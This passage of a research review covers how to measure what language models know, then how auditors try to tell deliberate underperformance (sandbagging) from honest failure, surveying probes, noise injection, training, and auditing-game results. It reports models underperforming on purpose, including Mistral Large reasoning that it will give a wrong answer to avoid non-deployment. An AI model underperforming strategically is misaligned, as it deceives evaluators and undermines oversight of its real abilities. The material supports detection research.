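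On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. The background conditions include the prompt and the sampling method, so failure with one prompt does not rule out the ability. Success must be reliable so that luck doesn't count. A program that chooses every token at random will occasionally write "Yoko Ono", but this doesn't show that it knows anything about her.

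Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether an output is directed at a task by changing the input. The answer should change if the difference matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. A model that is really adding should give a new answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when the user rewords the question as "the sum of 23 and 34". The model that was told to say 57 fails this test.

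The test is less helpful for the Lennon question. The answer should change to Priscilla Presley if "Heartbreak Hotel" replaces "Imagine", and it should stay the same if only the wording changes. A model that has memorized a link from each song to a spouse would pass both checks. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour can't always settle which explanation is best and that evaluators may have to intervene inside the model. Here, evaluators could replace Lennon with Elvis Presley in the hidden states and check whether the answer changes to match. They could also choose songs that never appear alongside the singer's spouse in the training data, as Yang and colleagues tried to do for SOCRATES.

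Reliable right answers therefore set a lower bound on which questions a model can answer, but they don't show that it took the intermediate steps an evaluator imagines. Someone who only wants the name of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" gets it whether the model computed it or memorized it. The difference matters when an evaluator expects the model to do as well on new combinations of facts. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model knows who performed "Imagine" should ask it that question directly.

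### A proof about telling inputs apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of the lower-bound claim for the ability to tell inputs apart, which is more basic than knowledge. Mahran describes every agent, whether model or evaluator, by sorting inputs into cells, with two inputs in the same cell if the agent can't distinguish them.

The main assumption is that an agent's reply depends only on the cell its input falls into, so two inputs in the same cell get the same reply. If no reply is right for both, the agent must get at least one wrong. A model that correctly names the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" and of "Heartbreak Hotel" can therefore tell the two questions apart.

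Mahran defines the echo test to find the most that an evaluator can learn in this way. The evaluator sends the model an input and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that input. Let Π_A be the evaluator's cells and Π_B the model's. The model can pass on every input if and only if each cell of Π_B lies inside a single cell of Π_A, which means the model draws every distinction the evaluator draws. Passing doesn't show whether the model draws finer distinctions. Mahran also proves that no other test this evaluator can grade would reveal more about which distinctions the model draws.

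In Mahran's worked example, the inputs are 20 solutions to a math problem. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, and the evaluator looks only at the final answer. A model that mistakes an 8 for a 3 fails. A model that reads the reasoning and one that ignores it can both pass with identical replies. If a second evaluator checks the reasoning, passing also shows that the model can distinguish valid from flawed solutions.

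The proof needs several conditions:

- The model carries nothing over from one question to the next, and it always gives the same reply to the same input.
- The evaluator tries every input that the conclusion is meant to cover. Otherwise, the two inputs that the model confuses may never come up.
- For a failure to show that a distinction is missing, the model must also cooperate, meaning that it passes whenever it is able to.

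Random sampling breaks the first condition, because a model that can't tell two inputs apart may then pass on both by luck. Suppose its reply is acceptable for one input with probability p₁ and for the other with probability p₂. No reply is acceptable for both, so p₁ + p₂ is at most 1, and the chance of passing on both, p₁p₂, is at most ¼. If the evaluator tries each input m times, the chance of passing every time is at most 4⁻ᵐ, or about 0.1% for m = 5.

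Nobody can try every possible prompt, and Mahran accepts that real models tell inputs apart by degrees. But even when all the conditions hold, the bound covers very little of what people mean by knowledge. A program that copies its input back tells all inputs apart and passes the echo test, but it knows nothing about Lennon. A model that gives the wrong spouse can presumably still tell "Imagine" from other songs. Mahran says that telling inputs apart is necessary for competence but not sufficient.

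The same limit applies to probes. If a probe gives different readings for two hidden states, the states must differ. They may still differ when the readings are the same, because the probe may ignore the difference.

### Scoring answers from the inside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to measure how much more models know than their outputs show. For this they needed a definition of knowledge that applies to both outputs and hidden states. They chose ranking, so a model knows a fact to the extent that it scores right answers above wrong ones:

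K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

For example, suppose the question is who John Lennon's second wife was. There are two right candidates, which are different forms of the same name, and three wrong ones. The external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while the internal score can use its hidden states. The numbers are invented:

| Candidate | Right or wrong | External score | Internal score |
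|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia Powell | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Yoko Ono | Right | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Linda McCartney | Wrong | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Yoko Ono Lennon | Right | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Pattie Boyd | Wrong | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. By the external score, "Yoko Ono" ranks above "Linda McCartney" and "Pattie Boyd", and "Yoko Ono Lennon" ranks above only "Pattie Boyd", so K is 3/6, or 50%. By the internal score, "Yoko Ono" ranks above all three wrong answers and "Yoko Ono Lennon" ranks above two, so K is 5/6, or 83%. The relative gap is (83 − 50) ÷ 50, or about 67%. The model would most often answer "Cynthia Powell", but the score from its hidden states would rank "Yoko Ono" first.

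Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score. They call knowledge of a fact perfect if K is 100%. In the example, neither score gives a K of 100%, because both rank "Cynthia Powell" above "Yoko Ono Lennon".

They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer, sampled 1,000 more and had another language model mark them. If the reference answer was not among them, they added it. They then compared three external scores with one internal score:

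- the probability that the model produces the answer;
- the same probability, adjusted for the answer's length;
- the probability that the model calls the answer correct when a prompt shows it the question and the answer;
- the output of a linear probe that reads the model's hidden state for the question and answer together (the internal score).

The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap between the probe and the best external score averaged 40%, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external score always came from asking the model to judge the answer. So asking models to judge answers identified some right answers that they were unlikely to produce, and the probe identified still more.

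For 56% of the questions, none of the sampled answers was right. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also requires that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1% and that no other form of it appeared. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because a random ranking would rarely put the right answer first. The reported counts imply that the models gave more than 200 different answers to a typical question about a spouse.

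One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses". With two right and four wrong candidates, there were eight pairs:

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
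| Probability of calling the answer correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

By the definition, Gemma has perfect internal knowledge of this fact because the probe scored both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. But it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%. K measures whether right answers score higher than wrong ones, which is less than most people would require for knowing a fact.

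### Does the probe supply the knowledge?

The main objection to *Inside-Out* is that the probe needed training, so the knowledge it reveals may come partly from the probe. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on up to 2,000 questions with labeled answers, whereas the external scores involved no training.

The probe can't have memorized the answers, because its training questions were about different facts and didn't reveal who makes the Volvo B58. A linear probe also has little capacity to work out an answer for itself. Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on questions that the model usually got right, with one right and one wrong answer to each, to teach it to recognize right answers and not just questions that the model finds easy. The probe can't just be repeating the model's output probabilities either, since its top-ranked answer was sometimes one that the model almost never produces.

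The probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that when models generated their own answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer text did as well as probes of hidden states, or better. *Inside-Out* compares its probe with output probabilities but not with a trained classifier of this kind. Adding that comparison would show how much of the 40% gap depends on access to the model's hidden states.

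Villuri and colleagues also asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion follows from some premises. It answered yes every time, and half of the conclusions were invalid, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers carried no information about validity. A linear probe on the model's activations could still separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. Given a random conclusion of each kind, the probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time, even for types of argument that were not in its training data.

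Most of this information had reached the model's output. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time. But the model always answered "yes", because the "yes" score was too high for valid and invalid conclusions alike. When Villuri and colleagues subtracted a constant from that score, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the output scores did almost as well as the probe, at 98% against 99%.

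They conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This holds in their logic task, but it can't fully explain the results of *Inside-Out*. K compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change their ranking. Gekhman and colleagues also credited the models with any ranking they could get from the output probabilities, and the probe still did better. Perhaps information about obscure facts reaches the output less completely than a judgment about logic.

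Another way to answer the objection is to avoid using a probe. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives a model only the first token of the right answer and tests whether it can produce the rest. For comparison, it also gives the model the start of a wrong answer of the same type that the model rates about equally likely. If a model completes "Yo" as "Yoko Ono", and the comparison shows that it doesn't do the same with any plausible start, the rest of the name must have come from the model. The hint provides part of the answer, but the test uses no trained classifier that could supply the rest.

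### Is information that nobody can use still knowledge?

A related objection is that information in a hidden state isn't knowledge if nobody can use it. A song title is enough to identify the performer if the reader has a music encyclopedia. Similarly, a powerful enough decoder could produce "John Lennon" from a hidden state that represents only "Imagine". It would be odd to say that the model knew the performer when the decoder supplied that fact.

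Gekhman and colleagues can reply that their finding has a practical use. When they let the probe choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It rose to 32.0% when the reference answer was always among the candidates. But the larger gain requires someone to supply the right answer first, so it is useful for measurement, not for answering questions.

More importantly, the researcher is using the information here. *Inside-Out* doesn't test whether changing the information inside the model would change its answers, so it doesn't show that the model itself can use the information. The reinforcement learning in *Beyond Reasoning* might not help with the most deeply hidden facts, because it needs occasional right answers to reinforce and these models gave none in 1,000 attempts.

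### Three standards for knowing

Much of the disagreement comes from using different standards for what it means to know something. The claims that a fact is active, that the model uses it and that the model can state it each suggest a standard. The table applies all three to the fact that Lennon performed "Imagine", in a run where the model got the two-hop question wrong:

| The model knows a fact if ... | Test | Result for Lennon | Main weakness |
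|---|---|---|---|
| its content can be decoded | Read the hidden states of the failed run | Often passes when the tool is Patchscopes | The tool may add the fact or miss it |
| the model can use it | Replace Lennon with another performer and see whether the answer changes to match | Unknown for most failures | The change may be in the wrong place or too weak |
| the model would state it under some reasonable prompt | Ask who performed "Imagine" | Passes, given how Biran and colleagues chose the questions | It doesn't show what happened in the failed run |

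A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke lines, it apparently used a character count that the Jacobian lens did not show. In the "Volvo Buses" example, the probe found the right answer, but Gemma didn't state it under the one prompt that Gekhman and colleagues used.

Whether behaviour gives a lower bound also depends on the standard for knowing. If knowing a fact means being able to state it, a model that reliably states it knows it, almost by definition. If knowing requires that a particular tool can decode the fact, a right answer doesn't guarantee that the model knows it, because the tool may fail to detect it. If knowing requires use, the answer "Yoko Ono" shows that the model could use something that led to her, but this may have been a memorized link that bypasses Lennon.

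Whether a model meets the third standard for the final answer depends on which prompts count as reasonable. If prompts that allow written reasoning count, a model that can name the spouse only after writing down Lennon's name meets the standard for the whole question too.

A reasonable prompt shouldn't contain the answer, and additional training goes beyond prompting. Harding and Sharadin identify a bare model by its weights, as does Mahran, so a model that has had more training is strictly speaking a different one. It can still provide evidence about the original, especially if the training contained none of the facts being tested. The passages that Calderon and colleagues used are a borderline case, because they don't contain the answer but provide far more context than an ordinary question does.

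Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out much of what looks like hidden knowledge. *Inside-Out* leaves this possibility open, because its definition of knowledge covers every way of phrasing a question but its experiments used only one, to save computation. The obvious test would be to repeat the 9% of questions where the probe's top-ranked answer was one the model never gave, using new wordings and the passages from Wikipedia. If Gemma then completed the passage about the B58 with "Volvo Buses", it would have known the fact all along by the third standard. If no prompt ever brought the answer out, the probe would still be the only evidence that Gemma knew it.

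## Telling deliberate underperformance from honest failure

When a model names the wrong spouse even though its hidden states represent John Lennon, an evaluator may suspect sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) follows van der Weij et al. in defining sandbagging as strategic underperformance during an evaluation. A model underperforms when it shows clearly less ability than it has, and the underperformance is strategic when the model or its developer causes it deliberately.

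Showing that a model underperformed deliberately requires separate evidence of ability and intent. The right content in a hidden state may suggest that the model could have done better, but it does not show why the model did worse.

Most research on sandbagging uses models that researchers have caused to underperform, in one of three ways:

- They instruct the model to do badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment by van der Weij and colleagues in which the prompt told a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. With other instructions, the model readily gave the right answer.
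- They train the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a certain password. Researchers call such a model password-locked.
- They give the model a reason to do badly. Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, to do its best on school math problems. It then read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved only 66.6% of 30 problems, and its written reasoning for one wrong answer ended: "Therefore, I will provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range."

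In each case the researchers can check what the model is capable of by changing the instruction, supplying the password or reversing the note, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model usually can't. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that this makes sandbagging hard to detect, since sandbagging means performing below a capability that may be unknown. Decoding hidden states seems to offer a way around this problem by showing directly what information the model has.

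### What one decoded name is worth

If a model has the right content inside it and still answers wrongly, that doesn't show it was holding back, because an honest model can fail in the same way. For example, the bridge entity, such as Lennon, may appear too late for the model to use. Biran and colleagues decoded the bridge entity in 57% of the cases that LLaMA 3 70B answered wrongly, and nothing suggests that the model was sandbagging.

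Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is sandbagging on a test, and then decodes the bridge entity behind one of its wrong answers. Suppose also that the bridge entity would be decodable in 95% of deliberate failures. That figure is an assumption, and a generous one. In 10,000 such cases, we would expect:

| | Cases | Bridge entity decodable |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate failures | 100 | 95 |
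| Honest failures | 9,900 | 5,643 |

The auditor finds the bridge entity in 5,738 cases, 95 of which are deliberate. Finding it therefore raises the probability that a failure is deliberate from 1% to about 1.7%. Even if every deliberate failure contained the bridge entity, that probability would still round to 1.7%.

The low starting point is part of the reason, but the finding is also weak evidence because honest failures produce it more than half the time. Even an auditor who began at 50%, perhaps because of other evidence, would end at only 62.5%.

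### Why more questions may not help

Weak evidence can accumulate across several wrong answers. Each decoded bridge entity multiplies the odds of sandbagging by 0.95 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.67. If the auditor decoded one for each of nine wrong answers in a row, and the nine were independent, the odds would rise by a factor of 99 and the probability from 1% to 50%.

But this depends on 57% being the right rate for this model's honest failures. Across the six models that Biran and colleagues studied, the rate ranged from 41% to 78%. At 78%, the same nine findings would raise the probability only to about 6%. Testing more questions gives a more precise estimate of how often the bridge entity appears in this model's failures, but not of how often it would appear if those failures were honest.

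The auditor therefore needs a matched baseline of honest failures by the same model or a very similar one, on the same kinds of question and read with the same tool. This is hard to get for a model under suspicion, because nobody knows which of its failures are honest. An earlier version of the model might provide one, if the auditor has reason to trust that version.

### Five models and a team of auditors

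*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the research organization FAR.AI, tested how well auditors can detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking challenges, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. Two models were password-locked. The red team tried to make its sandbaggers' mistakes look natural and gave some models harmless quirks that might cause false alarms.

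In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of staff time to read the models' answers, try different prompts and probe hidden states. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely it thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Actual behaviour | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
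| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have done slightly better on average. After the first phase, the team even described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". The team may have overstated its confidence because the rules rewarded extreme estimates. Five models are also too few to establish general error rates.

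The blue team misjudged Yew because it used the wrong baseline. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a larger model. The team had Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted reference but didn't know it was a perfect match. It expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size, so it treated ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

Probes gave the most useful evidence in the first phase. The blue team trained them to tell apart a model's hidden states when it played honest and dishonest characters. Such probes are meant to detect deception rather than the right answer, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests and generally fell when the researchers supplied its password. The difference remained after controlling for whether each answer was right, so the scores did not merely reflect mistakes.

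The deception probes also reacted to double negatives, which the honest model Baobab used constantly. They failed to reveal Oak's sandbagging, and in tic-tac-toe they tended to give Cedar higher deception scores when it played well than when it blundered. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, although doing so would have led it towards Cedar.

### Signs that honest failures might share

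For any proposed sign of sandbagging, the important question is how often it also appears when a model is trying its best. The evidence is uneven:

| Possible sign | Models made to underperform | Models not holding back |
|---|---|---|
| The right final answer is decodable | Not measured on two-hop questions | 33% to 65% of two-hop failures; 2% or less in sums of atomic numbers |
| Noise in the weights raises accuracy | Often, but not always | Sometimes, usually by less |
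| Brief training raises accuracy | Often, sometimes to full ability | Sometimes |
| The failure persists with written reasoning | Yes, in some experiments | Rare for two known facts, common in some other tasks |
| Answers favor certain positions | Strongly in some models | Usually more weakly |
| Attention heads are less closely linked | In all four models tested | Not measured for honest failures |

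### Finding the right final answer

Decoding "Yoko Ono" from a model's hidden states, rather than only "Lennon", is weak evidence that its wrong answer was deliberate. Biran and colleagues decoded the right final answer in half of LLaMA 3 70B's honest failures. Even if the right answer could be decoded in every case of sandbagging, finding it would only double the odds of sandbagging, raising a probability of 1% to just under 2%.

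The same sign could be much stronger for sums of atomic numbers, where the correct sum was among the top two numbers in at most 2% of honest failures. If it appeared in 95% of deliberate failures, finding it would raise the probability that a failure was deliberate from 1% to about 32%. But nobody has measured how often it appears in deliberate failures, and a sandbagging model may never work out the right answer.

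Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, give some reason to take that possibility seriously. They made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters underperform on multiple-choice science questions, then compared the average hidden state in honest and underperforming runs. Let v be the direction from the underperforming average to the honest one, with length 1, and let t be the honest average's position along it. During an underperforming run, they changed the hidden state h at one layer to

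h + (t − h·v) v

This edit moves h to the honest position along v and leaves the rest of h unchanged. It restored the ability in 28 of 33 models that had been made to underperform by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with a median recovery of 96% of the lost accuracy. It failed on models made to underperform by a fourth method, a kind of training that changes the hidden states much more broadly.

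The edit worked only at certain layers. Tan and colleagues propose that early layers record an intention to underperform, which a later layer uses when choosing an answer. An edit made too early would be overwritten, and one made too late couldn't change the choice. If so, a model might turn towards a wrong answer before it has fully worked out the right one.

The edit uses the same v and t for every question, so it can't supply the individual answers. The recovery is therefore good evidence that the models already had the ability. It is weaker evidence of intent, because a uniform correction can also repair honest failures, as it did for the small model that called every argument valid. To calculate v, an auditor also needs runs in which the model is known to be doing its best.

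### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues add random noise to a model's weights and see whether its score goes up. Noise normally damages a model, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability. They try 100 levels of noise with five random draws each, then divide the best score by the score without noise.

| Model and test | Trying its best | Underperforming |
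|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, school science | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, school math | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Phi-3 Medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral Large, school math with the developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The best of 500 attempts looks good partly by luck, but this applies to both columns. For Mistral Large, two noisy versions solved all 30 problems, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the developer's note.

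The larger problem is that the models that weren't deliberately underperforming had higher scores to begin with. A model that already scores 90% can't improve by a factor of more than 1.11. Phi-3 Medium's factor of 10.29 means it started below 10%. Random guessing on four-option questions would get about 25%, so noise that only made the model guess at random would have more than doubled its score. A fairer comparison would use a model whose poor performance isn't deliberate.

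Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method after their game. Noise raised models' scores by an average factor of 1.09 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. On some tests Cedar's score rose by a factor of 1.25, but it often rose almost as much after Cedar had received its password and was no longer sandbagging.

The test can also miss sandbagging. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) applied it to two password-locked Mistral models in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. With noise, the models answered about 16% of questions correctly, whereas with five worked examples in the prompt they answered 58% and 51% correctly.

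None of these three studies tested honest two-hop failures. Models would probably recover the right answer in some of those cases too, since they sometimes answer correctly even after a patch in a random direction.

### Training on a single example

In the second phase of the auditing game, the blue team trained models on one correct solution to a test question and then retested them. This fully restored Cedar's performance on the tests they tried and convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers later ran that test, the training raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised the score by only 13, so the training had done more than undo the sandbagging.

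Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science, and so did the trusted reference model on some of the reasoning puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so models could copy the winning game, and most reached almost 100%.

The AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, distinguishes removing sandbagging from detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to measure a model's abilities can train every model and use the higher of its scores before and after training, without finding out why the first score was low. Detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

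Training repairs some honest multi-step failures, such as those on questions about historical dates, so recovery after training doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. It doesn't repair others, such as failures on questions about invented people who never appeared in text combining the relevant facts. A model that doesn't recover may still be sandbagging. Ordinary fine-tuning brought Niyigaba and colleagues' two password-locked models to only 18% to 39%, far below what they could do with five examples in the prompt.

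The amount of training affects what an auditor can infer from a jump in accuracy. One example can't teach a model hundreds of facts, so if its accuracy jumps on many unrelated questions after training on just one, it must already have known most of what it needed. But it may not have been hiding anything, since the example could have shown an honest model what kind of answer the test required.

### When writing out the steps doesn't help

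Written reasoning should be a better test for simple recall, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered nearly all of Greenblatt's questions when it could reason in writing. If a model can state both facts and has room to write them down, but still often answers incorrectly, running out of layers is a poor explanation for its errors.

Suppose that such failures persist in 90% of sandbagging cases and 5% of honest ones. A persistent failure would then raise the probability of sandbagging from 1% to about 15%. These rates are invented, but they show why a sign's rarity among honest models matters more than its presence in almost every sandbagger.

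This works only for tasks in which written reasoning normally solves the problem. On AgentCoMa's everyday problems, honest models often failed even when they could write out every step. So an auditor would first have to show that comparable models succeed at the task.

The written reasoning may also contain direct evidence of a plan to underperform, as when Mistral Large's reasoning mentioned staying below a threshold. An honest failure would not normally include such a plan. But the absence of a plan is weak evidence of an honest failure, because the models that Taylor and colleagues trained to sandbag underperformed without writing about it. Even if written reasoning fixes the failure, the model might still have been underperforming deliberately when it had to answer at once.

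### Which options the model chooses

Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to check whether someone is faking memory loss. A person who really can't remember should score about as well as chance, so one who scores much worse probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, looked for below-chance scores in three small models that he had told to underperform. With ten options per question, chance is 10%, and the lowest score any model got in any of four subjects was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. When he instead told the models to pick the least likely answer, their scores fell as low as 2.4%, so they could avoid right answers but did not interpret "underperform" as an instruction to do so.

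The third model, Llama 3 8B, did underperform, but mainly by favoring options in the middle of the list. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the answer options. The model chose E for 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after. With the options rotated, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Its overall accuracy was 38% when it was not underperforming.

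Favoring certain answer positions can be a sign that a model's low score doesn't reflect its ability, but honest models do this too. One model Cacioli tested chose the last option 18.8% of the time under normal instructions, almost twice as often as if it had chosen all options equally. He found the strong shift in only one model and did not establish how often other kinds of prompt would cause a false alarm.

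Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, provide a baseline of honest failure, which most of this research lacks. They lowered the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on a smaller model's answers, then compared its mistakes with the smaller model's on questions the original 4-billion-parameter model got right. At its lowest scores, the altered model chose the same answer letter in up to 97% of its new mistakes, compared with at most 27% for the smaller model.

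When the two models had about the same accuracy, the difference was smaller, at 46% against 27%. They also missed different questions, with the altered model solving 41% of the hardest third and the weaker model 15%. But people who sorted the mistakes by type, such as calculation or comprehension errors, found no difference. When the task was to write commands for software tools, the altered model's mistakes closely resembled the weaker model's. Even with a good baseline, the result depends on which features of the mistakes the auditor compares.

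Gan and colleagues also calculate the lowest expected accuracy for a model with no information about the correct answers. If each letter is correct for a share p of the questions, and the model chooses that letter with frequency q regardless of the question, its expected accuracy is the sum of p × q over all letters. This sum can't be lower than the smallest p, which is 25% when four letters are correct equally often. When told to aim for very low scores, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 1.2% right, so their choices clearly depended on the correct answers in some way.

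Gan and colleagues say that a very low score does not prove intent. An honest two-hop failure could produce one too. Suppose that every question asks for the capital of a character's country, and that the options always include the country itself. A model that tends to stop at the bridge entity would choose "Denmark" for Hamlet and repeat this mistake on other questions. It could score well below 25% without working out the right answers. Before treating a very low score as a sign of sandbagging, an auditor should check whether the wrong options include the bridge entity.

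### Attention heads that work together less

Niyigaba and colleagues looked for a sign of deliberate underperformance in how a model's attention heads work together. Each layer has several heads, which gather different information from earlier positions. They gave four models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They then measured how closely the outputs of each pair of heads varied together across the questions.

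For each condition, they linked the 25% of pairs of heads with the strongest relationship. They used separate honest runs to group heads that tend to vary together. When the models underperformed, the heads had fewer links within their groups. This held in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models and four ways of forming the groups.

The average share of possible links that connected a head to others in its group fell by only 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest instructions changed this share by up to 0.24 points, so the smallest drops were only slightly larger than the effect of rewording.

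The researchers then switched off a small share of the heads that had lost the most links. In all 16 comparisons, this restored more accuracy than switching off randomly chosen heads did on average, and it lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points. Measuring lost links therefore helps find parts of the model that contribute to the underperformance, which decoding an answer does not.

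The main comparison doesn't yet distinguish sandbagging from honest failure, because both conditions used the same questions and differed in their instructions. The heads may have been responding to an instruction to do badly, or to any unusual instruction. The comparison also doesn't separate honest right answers from honest wrong ones. A useful next step would be to measure the links on questions that a model gets wrong while trying its best. If the links weaken there too, weak links are a sign of failure in general.

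### Models made to fail and models that choose to

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform. An instructed model has the instruction in its prompt, so a probe may detect the instruction rather than the underperformance. A password-locked model may have learned only a habit of answering badly when the password is missing. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such models may not clearly represent themselves as deliberately underperforming.

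A model that sandbagged for its own reasons could be easier or harder to detect than a password-locked model, which is trained to underperform. It might have to reason about when and how to underperform, which could leave traces in its writing or hidden states. But it might resist attempts to bring out its ability, whereas trained underperformance can disappear after one example. Success with password-locked models is therefore only limited evidence that a method would work on a model that chose to underperform.

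Auditors can study choice more directly by changing what the model stands to lose. *Propensities Please* describes a harmless data-analysis test, presented in the prompt as a measure of whether a model could falsify research. According to the prompt, the model has already answered ten questions correctly and will lose some of its capabilities if it gets more right. An auditor could compare its answers with the ones it gives to the same questions without the warning. A drop in accuracy with the warning would show that the model is willing to sandbag, though not that it had done so on any other test.

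If a model honestly fails to name Yoko Ono, that failure should not depend on what happens to the model afterwards. But almost any change to a prompt can change scores. In the auditing game, even irrelevant additions sometimes improved honest models as much as sandbagging ones. The comparison therefore needs a control such as the one Tice and colleagues used for Mistral Large, a similar note saying that the model would not be deployed if it did *poorly*. If the score falls only when doing well has bad consequences for the model, that is evidence of strategy, which decoding "John Lennon" from the model can't provide.
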